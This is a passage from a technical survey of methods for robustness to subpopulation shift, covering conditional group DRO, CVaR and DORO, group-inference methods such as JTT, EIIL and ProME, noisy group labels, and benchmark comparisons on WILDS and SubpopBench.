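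The group is unknown at test time, so by default MEDRO averages the outputs of its heads. If the heads are linear, their average is a single linear head, so the final predictor has the same form as group DRO's. The improvement on these datasets would then have to come from the features the network learns during training, not from applying different rules to different groups.

### Conditional group DRO

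A designer may have unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will be used. Ordinary group DRO can't use them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, fix the distribution of inputs at the observed target distribution $Q_X$ and treat only the relation between inputs and labels as uncertain:

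$$\min_\theta\ \max_\gamma\ \sum_d\gamma_d\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_d(y\mid x)}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The weights $\gamma_d$ are non-negative and add up to one. In a simulation with two source domains, this method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO or ERM for every training-data mixture tested. The worst case was taken over the method's own uncertainty set, so the comparison favours it.

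Conditional group DRO doesn't fit subpopulation shift exactly. When the test data are a mixture of domains, the chance that an example comes from a given domain depends on the input, so an image typical of hospital A probably follows A's labelling rule. But conditional group DRO blends the domains' rules in the same proportions for every input, so its uncertainty set may not contain the true test distribution. This set coincides with that of ordinary group DRO when all domains have the same distribution of inputs. In that case, the statistical results of Guo and colleagues also apply to ordinary group DRO with logistic regression.

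Logistic regression makes the problem simpler than it looks. With labels 0 and 1, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q_X}\big[\log(1+e^{\theta^\top x})\big]-\theta^\top\sum_d\gamma_dm_d,\qquad m_d=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q_X}\big[x\,P_d(y=1\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every domain and needs no labels. The domains differ only in the vector $m_d$, which has one entry per feature.

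Estimating $m_d$ is harder, because it combines the target's inputs with domain $d$'s labelling rule. Guo and colleagues train a classifier on domain $d$ and apply it to the target inputs. They correct its bias using its errors on labelled examples from $d$, with more weight on examples that resemble the target. The remaining bias depends on the *product* of the classifier's error and the error in the weights. If each is off by about 10%, the remaining bias is on the order of 1%, so neither has to be very accurate.

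They solve the resulting problem with an algorithm called Mirror Prox. Each iteration takes a trial step in both the parameters and the domain weights, then goes back and takes the real step using the gradients at the trial point. This reduces the oscillation that occurs when the parameters minimise what the domain weights maximise. The optimisation error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ in Sagawa and colleagues' bound. But each iteration uses the full dataset, whereas an iteration of Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm needs only one example.

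The main theorem concerns the error caused by limited data. A direct argument gives an error of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ in the parameters, where $d$ is now the number of features and $n$ the size of the smallest source domain. At that rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data. Guo and colleagues approximate the objective with a quadratic function and improve the rate to $\sqrt{d/n}$, at which halving the error takes four times as much data. This matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression on a single source.

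The better rate depends on the domains differing from each other. Its constant contains the factor $1+1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures how far the vectors $m_d$ are from being linearly dependent. If two domains have nearly the same vector, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The theorem also assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d^3$. With 20 features, each domain needs far more than 8,000 examples, and the requirement is impractical for photographs with thousands of learned features.

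It is also difficult to put a margin of error on a robust model's parameters, because the estimates may not be even approximately normally distributed. Guo and colleagues demonstrate this with 500 simulated datasets, each with two domains of 400 examples, and identify two causes. When the domains are very similar, many different weightings of them are almost equally bad for the model, so small changes in the data make the estimated weights jump. When one domain dominates, its weight is at or near the upper limit of one, so the estimate can err in only one direction. In both situations, standard confidence intervals can fail, and so can the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Guo and colleagues instead use random perturbations to account for uncertainty in the weights, then apply standard theory to the parameters. They prove that the resulting intervals are valid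 in both situations and shrink at the usual rate as the data grow.

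## What can be done when group labels are missing or wrong?

All three families rely on domain or group labels in training. Even conditioned predictors that infer the domain from a batch at test time learn to do so from training data sorted by domain.

Group labels are often missing, partly because collecting them takes work. For CivilComments, annotators have to read each comment and record every demographic identity it mentions. Privacy rules may also forbid collecting such information, and an attribute can't be labelled until someone notices it. The remedies replace the labels with assumptions, some of which fail more easily than others.

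### Protecting every subpopulation above a given size

A designer who doesn't know the groups but believes that each makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can train the model to minimise the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). No group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss, so CVaR is an upper bound on the worst group's risk.

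In DRO terms, the uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the $n$ training examples that gives no example a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$. CVaR also has a dual form, which turns the search over reweightings into a search for one number:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\ell(\theta;(x,y))-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

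For example, suppose four of ten examples have losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other six each have a loss of 0.1. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 2.0. The dual form gives the same value at $\eta=1$, since $1+5\times(2/10)=2$. Suppose also that the real minority group consists of the examples with losses 1.0 and 0.6, and that the loss of 3.0 comes from a majority example with a wrong label. The group's risk is 0.8, so CVaR overstates it by a factor of 2.5, and half the training weight goes to the mislabelled example.

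A related method, $\chi^2$-DRO, limits the average squared change in the examples' weights instead of capping each weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, show that its risk is also an upper bound on the worst group's risk, and is never lower than CVaR when the limit is set from $\alpha$ as they specify. In the example, the $\chi^2$-DRO risk is 3.0 because the limit is loose enough to put all the weight on one example.

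Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, illustrate the pessimism with a regression problem. About 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy labels. The rest lie to the left and have exact labels that follow a line sloping the other way. ERM fits a line through the origin that follows the points on the right and misses those on the left. CVaR, which is meant to correct this, concentrates on noisy points on the right because they have most of the highest losses.

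Their alternative, marginal DRO, averages out the label noise by using the expected loss at each input, then looks for the worst subpopulation of inputs. In the regression problem, it finds the left side. Estimating the expected loss is difficult because it requires either several independent labels for each input or an assumption that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Under that assumption, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. The basic method also assumes that the label probabilities for a given input are the same in every group.

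### DORO: discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO were less accurate than ERM both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time removing the 200 with the highest loss under ERM. Trained on the remaining data, both methods were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both unreliable again but hardly affected ERM.

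DORO discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch, then applies CVaR or $\chi^2$-DRO to the rest. In the ten-example case, setting $\epsilon=0.1$ removes the mislabelled example, and the CVaR of the other nine is 0.82, close to the minority group's true risk of 0.8.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA and CivilComments have 16 overlapping groups each in these experiments, so their scores aren't comparable with those for the usual groups.

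| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved both methods on all three datasets, though some of the gains are within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still about twice ERM's 8.6.

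However, DORO cannot tell an outlier from a member of a neglected group, since both have high losses. CelebA's smallest group is about 0.8% of the data, so the $\epsilon$ of 1% that Zhai and colleagues used in several experiments could in principle discard the whole group. Their theoretical bound on the worst group's risk offers little protection. With $\epsilon=0.005$, the value that worked best in one of their tests, it allows a risk nearly 27 times the root-mean-square loss, whereas a limit of about 11 times holds for any model simply because the group is 0.8% of the data. The best $\alpha$ was also around 0.25, some thirty times the smallest group's share, so the CVaR bound doesn't cover the settings that work in practice.

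### Guessing the groups from a first model's mistakes

If ERM relies on a spurious correlation, its mistakes should fall mostly on the groups where the correlation fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a simple method, JTT:

1. Train a model by ERM, but stop early, before it fits every training example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
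3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples several times and every other example once.
4. Train a fresh model on the new set by ERM.

The stopping time and the number of copies have to be tuned. The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group DRO used group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
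| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up only 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the model's mistakes. On MultiNLI, where JTT helped least, the worst group made up 2.2% of the mistakes.

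The individual examples that JTT copies seem to matter little. When Liu and colleagues swapped each misclassified Waterbirds image for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore works mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, much as a designer with group labels would. The first model also misclassifies some waterbirds on water, and copying these images helps because waterbirds are rare in general. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by six points.

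JTT and CVaR both emphasise examples with high losses, but JTT selects them once and CVaR reselects them at every step. Liu and colleagues found that updating JTT's selection more often lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs to 77.1% with updates every 10.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced a method of the same name, EIIL, which uses a first model to divide the training data into two environments. EIIL freezes this reference model and gives each training example a probability of belonging to each environment. It adjusts these probabilities to maximise the IRMv1 penalty, so that the reference model looks as unstable as possible across the two environments. It then trains a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

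With two classes and cross-entropy loss, scaling up the reference model's outputs lowers the loss on every example the model classifies correctly and raises it on every example it misclassifies. The IRMv1 penalty measures how sensitive each environment's loss is to this scaling, so it is largest when one environment contains the correctly classified examples and the other contains the misclassified ones. EIIL and JTT start from essentially the same split but use it differently.

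### What must be true of the first model?

The first model has to rely on the spurious feature and not on the stable one. In the X-ray example where the marker reverses at hospital B, suppose the first model follows the marker alone. Separating the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong creates one environment where the marker always matches the diagnosis and one where it never does. The shadow matches the diagnosis 75% of the time in both, so an invariance method keeps the shadow and drops the marker.

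Suppose instead that the two hospitals supply equal amounts of data. The marker then matches only 55% of the time overall, and the first model follows the shadow. After the split, the shadow matches 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, so it looks unstable. The marker matches 55% of the time in both, so an invariance method would keep it. The final model would score 90% at A and 20% at B, whereas the first model scored 75% at both.

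Creager and colleagues prove that a reference model that uses only the spurious feature violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible, and that the best split for such a model separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. This split can work better than real domain labels. In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one supplied domain and 90% in the other, a much weaker contrast than the 100% and 0% this split gives. EIIL can still help when the reference model uses a mixture of features, as on Waterbirds, but the guarantee no longer holds.

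JTT also needs its first model to misclassify some training examples, because those are the examples it copies to train the second model. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that JTT can fail if the first model overfits the training data. For example, if the first model has memorised every waterbird on land, JTT has none of those images to copy.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can identify the spurious feature from inputs and labels alone. In their example, shape matches the label 75% of the time in the pooled data and colour matches it 85% of the time, independently given the label. One explanation is that shape is stable, while colour matches 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. Another is that colour is stable, while shape matches 80% of the time in one domain and 70%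 in the other. If the domains are the same size, both explanations give the same pooled data, so an algorithm can't use those data to tell them apart.

They tested this with two versions of Coloured MNIST, one for each explanation. The table gives accuracy in a test domain where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
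| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true domains | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does well when colour is spurious and badly when it isn't, because its first model relies mostly on colour in both cases. CVaR protects subpopulations defined by either feature, without requiring a choice about which one is spurious. This broad protection is one reason it is so pessimistic.

Lin and colleagues instead use extra information recorded with each example, such as its time or location. Their method learns to assign examples to environments from this information alone, choosing the assignment that makes the current features least stable. Unlike EIIL, it can't sort examples directly by whether the model classified them correctly. The extra information must be related to how the spurious feature varies, and it mustn't affect the relation between the stable feature and the label. Choosing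 this information therefore requires some knowledge of the data, but much less than labelling every example by group would.

### ProME

JTT and EIIL infer groups from one model and then train another, whose features may be quite different from the first's. *ProME*, from August 2026, introduces a method that infers environments from the network it is training. After a period of ordinary training, the method represents each class by a prototype, the average direction of that class's features. An example's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its cosine similarity to the other class's. If the features mostly encode background, a waterbird on land will have a low margin.

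The method splits the training examples at the median margin into two environments and continues training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, saving copies of the network during this training. It then freezes each copy's features and fits a new linear classifier on validation data with group labels, weighting all groups equally. The final model is the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

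Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used group labels in the same way and 83.4% for group DRO. The scores for the earlier methods come from their own papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

The inferred environments appear to contribute little to these results. Four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points on Waterbirds before the new classifier, but by only 1.25 points after it. The version without the invariance penalty ended at 90.7%, and the version with it ended at 90.3%. A median split also isolates a small minority poorly. In about 5% of the Waterbirds training images, the bird doesn't match its background, so even with a perfect ranking these images would make up only about 10% of the low-margin environment.

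The choice of labelled data for the final classifier matters much more. Fitting this classifier on group-balanced training data instead of validation data reduced accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 73.8%. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 87.6%.

### Noisy and uncertain labels

Group labels may also exist but be unreliable. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, study this problem for last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's features and refits only its final linear layer. This step usually balances the groups, either by discarding examples from large groups or by giving more weight to small ones. Stromberg and colleagues assume that each domain label is wrong with probability $p$. For a simplified model with unlimited data,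 they prove that both methods give the same worst-group accuracy, which falls as $p$ grows and reaches ERM's level at $p=1/2$.

Even a low rate of label errors does a lot of damage when the minority is small. Suppose there are two minority groups, each with 2.5% of the data, and two majority groups with 47.5% each. If 5% of domain labels are wrong, about 2.4% of the data are correctly labelled members of a given minority group, but another 2.4% are majority examples with that group's label, so half of the examples labelled as that group are really from the majority. Balancing the labelled groups then gives each true minority group about 12.6% of the weight instead of 25%, and only 8.2% if 10% of labels are wrong.

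RAD-UW ignores domain labels during training. It first fits a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough to set most weights to zero, in the hope that the features left are mainly spurious. It then refits the last layer, giving extra weight to the examples that this classifier got wrong. On CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD-UW had higher worst-group accuracy than balancing with domain labels once 10% of those labels were wrong. On Waterbirds, label noise made little difference because the retraining images came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced.

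RAD-UW's performance depends on which penalty is used to train the first classifier. Replacing the original penalty with the more common one on squared weights reduced worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 83.5% to 68.4%. RAD-UW may also be vulnerable to errors in the class labels, because a mislabelled example can look like a mistake by the first model and so receive extra weight. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that small amounts of such noise can seriously harm two-stage methods.

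Sometimes a label is uncertain because the example itself is ambiguous, such as a bird photographed on a shoreline. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, extend group DRO to these cases. They train a classifier on a small set with group labels to predict the attribute, then use its probabilities to divide each training example between groups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}$$

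$Q_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. If the classifier gives a 70% chance that a waterbird's background is land, the image counts as 0.7 of a waterbird on land and 0.3 of a waterbird on water. When every probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to group DRO with Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size.

Group DRO with predicted group probabilities, using group labels only for the validation set, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Ordinary group DRO, with labels for all the training data as well, scored 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so predicted groups can replace annotated ones on these datasets. Keeping the probabilities helps, because assigning each example to its most likely group, with the same attribute classifier, scored only 88.0% and 88.6%. With labels for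 only 5% of the validation set, the probabilistic version still scored 89.2% and 89.4%.

### The group labels in the validation set

Methods that train without group labels usually still use them to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning each method for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

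| Method | Waterbirds: tuned on average | Waterbirds: tuned on worst group | CelebA: tuned on average | CelebA: tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, both methods score below the ERM models in the same study, which were tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker regularisation and longer training, and under those conditions the first model stops making informative mistakes.

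A small labelled set may be enough for tuning. JTT still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone still has to know which attribute to label. A hospital that hasn't noticed the marker on its X-rays can't check whether a model relies on it.

A model can be selected without group labels, for example by its accuracy on the worst class. Zhai and colleagues tried choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, with and without DORO's discarding step, and found neither satisfactory. Results are more encouraging for XRM, which infers the groups without any group labels, even for validation. In the comparison in *ProME*, XRM combined with group DRO averaged 83.1% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, almost the same as group DRO with the true labels.

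## How do the families compare on the same data, and what do their gains cost?

Most of the scores so far come from studies that tested one new method against a few older ones, each with its own network and tuning. Fairer comparisons run every method on the same data. In several of these, simple baselines do about as well as the specialised methods.

### All three families on geographic data

Crasto and Rolf compared ERM, IRM, CORAL, group DRO and D3G (the method with one output head per domain) with their own form of domain conditioning, which uses the coordinates where each image was taken. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a location encoder turns latitude and longitude into further features, and a fusion module combines the two into a prediction. During training, a linear layer also predicts the domain from the location features, and the total loss is

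$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}$$

The domain loss encourages the location encoder to learn the boundaries between domains. The model does not need the linear layer after training, so at test time it requires coordinates but not domain labels. Unlike a label such as "Africa", coordinates can capture differences within a continent and similarities across its borders.

The main experiments used two location encoders. WRAP feeds the sines and cosines of the coordinates to a network trained from scratch. GeoCLIP starts from features that an earlier model learned by matching Flickr photographs to their locations. The experiments used four ways to combine location and image: appending the location features to the image features, scaling and shifting the image features with FiLM, multiplying each class's image score by its score at that location, and using the location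 to weight D3G's output heads.

The four datasets were FMoW, PovertyMap, iNat-Biomes and YFCC. iNat-Biomes has photographs of 8,142 species from 14 biomes, such as tundra and mangroves. YFCC has photographs from the United States in 100 classes, split into urban and rural. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for PovertyMap, which is scored by correlation.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst continent | PovertyMap, worst area | iNat-Biomes, worst biome | YFCC, worst area |
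|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1 | 47.6 | 0.45 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| IRM | 64.7 | 48.4 | 0.41 | – | – |
| CORAL | 65.3 | 49.4 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 65.0 | 50.0 | 0.41 | 51.5 | 48.2 |
| D3G with domain labels | 66.9 | 50.4 | 0.37 | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| Best model with coordinates | 66.6 | 55.8 | 0.57 | 71.1 | 49.2 |

On FMoW, the standard methods gain 0.8 to 2.8 points over ERM on the worst continent, while the best model with coordinates gains 8.2. On PovertyMap, every standard method scores below ERM, but the gaps are not large compared with the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05.

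The last row somewhat overstates performance, because it takes the best of up to eight versions on each dataset. On FMoW, the eight range from 49.1% to 55.8%, and two of them score below group DRO. The best way of combining location and image is D3G on FMoW, FiLM on PovertyMap and simple appending on the other two datasets. FiLM with GeoCLIP scores 49.8% on iNat-Biomes, below ERM. Crasto and Rolf leave open how to predict which method will suit a new dataset.

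They also chose when to stop training on FMoW by validation loss, not by accuracy on the worst continent. This may have worsened group DRO's results, which depend heavily on when training stops.

### How much of the gain comes from the coordinates?

Unlike the others, the models with coordinates condition on where an image comes from and receive more information about it. To separate the effects of these two differences, Crasto and Rolf replaced the location encoder with a learned code for each domain and kept the rest of the model. The table compares worst-group scores for the best combination on each dataset, which used GeoCLIP in every case.

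| Dataset and method | ERM | Conditioned on domain label | Conditioned on coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, D3G | 47.6 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| PovertyMap, FiLM | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| iNat-Biomes, appending | 53.1 | 49.9 | 71.1 |
| YFCC, appending | 48.1 | 48.3 | 49.2 |

On FMoW, half of the 8.2-point gain comes from the domain label and half from the coordinates. On the other datasets, essentially all of the gain comes from the coordinates. A photograph's rough location in the world helps the model identify the species, but the label "temperate forest" doesn't.

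On iNat-Biomes, average accuracy also rises, from 58.8% to 73.6%, so the model has more useful information everywhere. FMoW gives stronger evidence of robustness to subpopulation shift, because accuracy on the worst continent rises by 8.2 points while average accuracy falls by 0.5 points.

Appending GeoCLIP features of the coordinates, without domain labels or a domain loss, gives worst-group scores of 52.8% on FMoW, 0.53 on PovertyMap, 70.7% on iNat-Biomes and 49.2% on YFCC, all higher than any standard method's in the comparison. Adding the domain loss usually improves the scores a little more. It raises the best FMoW model from 54.0% to 55.8%, but the best PovertyMap model scores 0.57 with or without it.

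The study is therefore strong evidence for using location when it is available, but weaker evidence for choosing conditioning over the other two families. A model that takes coordinates as input can also be trained with group DRO or an invariance penalty, but Crasto and Rolf didn't test either combination.

### The *WILDS* baselines

FMoW and PovertyMap come from *WILDS*, where Koh and colleagues had already compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. The table shows the five datasets that involve subpopulation shift, alone or together with new domains.

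| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, worst area (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 code completion, method and class names | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

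The specialised methods beat ERM only on CivilComments, which is also the only pure case of subpopulation shift. Even there, the success of CORAL and IRM is weak evidence that invariance helps, because Koh and colleagues attribute their gains to the implementation, which sampled the minority domain more often.

The other four datasets also test on new years, countries, reviewers or code repositories. In FMoW, the difference in accuracy between regions appears only when the test images come from later years than the training images. Adding later images to the training data raised ERM's accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, a much larger improvement than any of the methods achieved. A method that only corrects the proportions of regions can't be expected to solve this problem. ERM's higher score in Crasto and Rolf's study is probably due largely to the larger pretrained network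 used there.

### SubpopBench

SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around their four basic shifts, is much broader. It covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then retrained the best setting with three random seeds. The benchmark doesn't include domain conditioning.

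The main result is that existing algorithms improve worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance, and not under attribute generalisation. This result comes from experiments without attribute labels for training or validation, so methods that need groups treat each class as a group. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss on the worst class, and LISA becomes equivalent to mixup, so the two have identical scores.

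This affects the finding about attribute imbalance. In MultiNLI, the three classes are equally common and the rare attribute is a negation word, so balancing the classes doesn't correct the attribute imbalance. Unsurprisingly, group DRO without attribute labels scored 64.1% on the worst group, below ERM's 66.4%. When Yang and colleagues supplied the labels, group DRO scored 76.0% and ERM 66.8%. On this dataset, at least, the problem was missing labels rather than the lack of a suitable algorithm.

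The next table averages worst-group accuracy over nine of the datasets. It leaves out the other three because the benchmark's summary figures for them don't match its detailed worst-group results. The researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set when they had attribute labels, so the scores in that column are upper limits. When they didn't have attribute labels, they chose settings by worst-class accuracy on the validation set.

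| Method | With attribute labels | Without attribute labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| IRM | 63.4 | – |
| MMD | 61.9 | – |
| JTT | 67.6 | 61.2 |
| Group DRO | 73.9 | 66.6 |
| LISA | 74.6 | 62.0 |
| Reweighting | 74.9 | 65.6 |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 73.5 | 68.5 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 72.0 | 69.7 |

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is an invariance method that, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features across domains. The two invariance methods tested, IRM and MMD, score below ERM on average even with settings chosen on the test data, but their results vary widely across datasets. IRM gains 5.4 points on Waterbirds and loses 15.8 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. MMD gains 14.8 on Waterbirds and loses 38.2 on CelebA.

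Unequal label frequencies might explain part of the CelebA result, but something else must also contribute. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only about 2% of the men, so features that match across genders can't predict hair colour well. The same argument applies even more strongly to Waterbirds, where the label frequencies differ more between the two backgrounds, yet MMD helped there.

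Without attribute labels, group DRO's advantage over ERM comes mainly from CelebA and CheXpert, where it gains 10.7 and 33.0 points. In both datasets, one label is much rarer than the other. On the remaining seven datasets, group DRO scores slightly below ERM on average.

### Balancing the data

Reweighting has the highest average in the table when attribute labels are available. It gives more weight to examples from small groups, so that every group has equal influence on the loss. A related method, subsampling, discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

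Both work because they break the link between attribute and label, and unlike group DRO they fix the groups' proportions in advance.

Subsampling discards a lot of data. On Waterbirds, it would keep 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 out of 4,795. But training is fast, and unlike weights, which lose most of their effect once a large network fits every training example, subsampling still works because the network never sees the discarded examples.

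Idrissi and colleagues had earlier found that balancing matched more complex methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. But their datasets had few classes and only two or three values of the attribute. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested the same seven methods with many more groups. They used style transfer to redraw photographs of birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in 20 visual styles, such as "cloud" or a school of painting. Crossing 20 classes with 20 styles gives 400 groups in each of 12 datasets.

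Each experiment used $K$ classes and $K$ styles, with each class paired with one style. The training set kept all the images for these $K$ pairs but only a fraction $\mu$ of the images for every other combination. The test set was balanced. With $K=2$ the setup resembles Waterbirds, and with $K=12$ there are 144 groups.

Simple balancing remained competitive on nearly all the eight datasets that Mussard and colleagues tested. Subsampling by group did particularly well when $\mu$ was small, sometimes beating every other method by a large margin. They suggest that group DRO can put too much weight on small or noisy groups, whereas subsampling keeps the proportions fixed.

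ERM caught up as the number of classes and styles grew. With $K=12$, no method that worked without group labels significantly beat it on any dataset. Mussard and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of styles makes the model rely less on any one of them.

The design of the experiment provides a simpler explanation. If the classes are the same size, the proportion of images in a given style that belong to the class paired with it is

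$$\frac{1}{1+\mu(K-1)}$$

With $\mu=0.1$, this proportion is 91% for two classes but 48% for twelve. Style is then a much less reliable clue, though still more informative than random guessing among twelve classes, which would be right 8% of the time. To test whether diversity itself helps, an experimenter would have to hold this proportion fixed while increasing $K$.

### Retraining only the last layer

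Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer of an ordinary ERM model on held-out data with balanced groups.

Retraining only the final layer, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does, can work if the network's features already describe both the bird and the background but the final layer gives the background too much weight. A linear layer has few parameters, so a small balanced dataset may be enough to correct it. With attribute labels, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' comparison on both Waterbirds (91.0%) and CelebA (90.4%).

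Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by balancing the data for only one part of the network at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Dominant shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
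| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the ERM features seem good enough, and the problem is how the classifier uses them. Under attribute imbalance, only better features help, and only slightly. This fits the distinction between ERM's two failures. Refitting the last layer can stop a model from using car parks to recognise schools, but it can't help the model use courtyards if its features don't represent them.

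DFR also needs enough held-out data. On NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, its worst-group accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 37.6% for ERM. CRT, which refits the classifier on balanced training data instead, reached 43.3%, so DFR's low accuracy may well be due to the small validation set, which has only about 25 images for each combination of object and context.

The composition of the held-out data matters too. Without attribute labels, DFR still scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, while CRT scored 76.3%. DFR probably benefited from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, which practitioners would rarely have.

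### What happens to average accuracy and precision?

With unlimited data, no method can have a lower average loss on the training mixture than ERM, because ERM minimises that loss. In Crasto and Rolf's FMoW experiments, IRM, CORAL and group DRO all lost about two points of average accuracy. The drop in accuracy can be much larger. The next table uses results from Yang and colleagues for models trained with attribute labels.

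| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ERM | 80.9 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 8.1 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.1 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 9.8 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.1 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 3.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 91.4 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
| CheXpert | ERM | 86.9 | 50.2 | 37.6 | 8.6 |
| CheXpert | Group DRO | 78.9 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
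| Hospital notes | ERM | 91.1 | 18.7 | 63.1 | 2.1 |
| Hospital notes | Group DRO | 76.1 | 72.6 | 25.7 | 22.2 |

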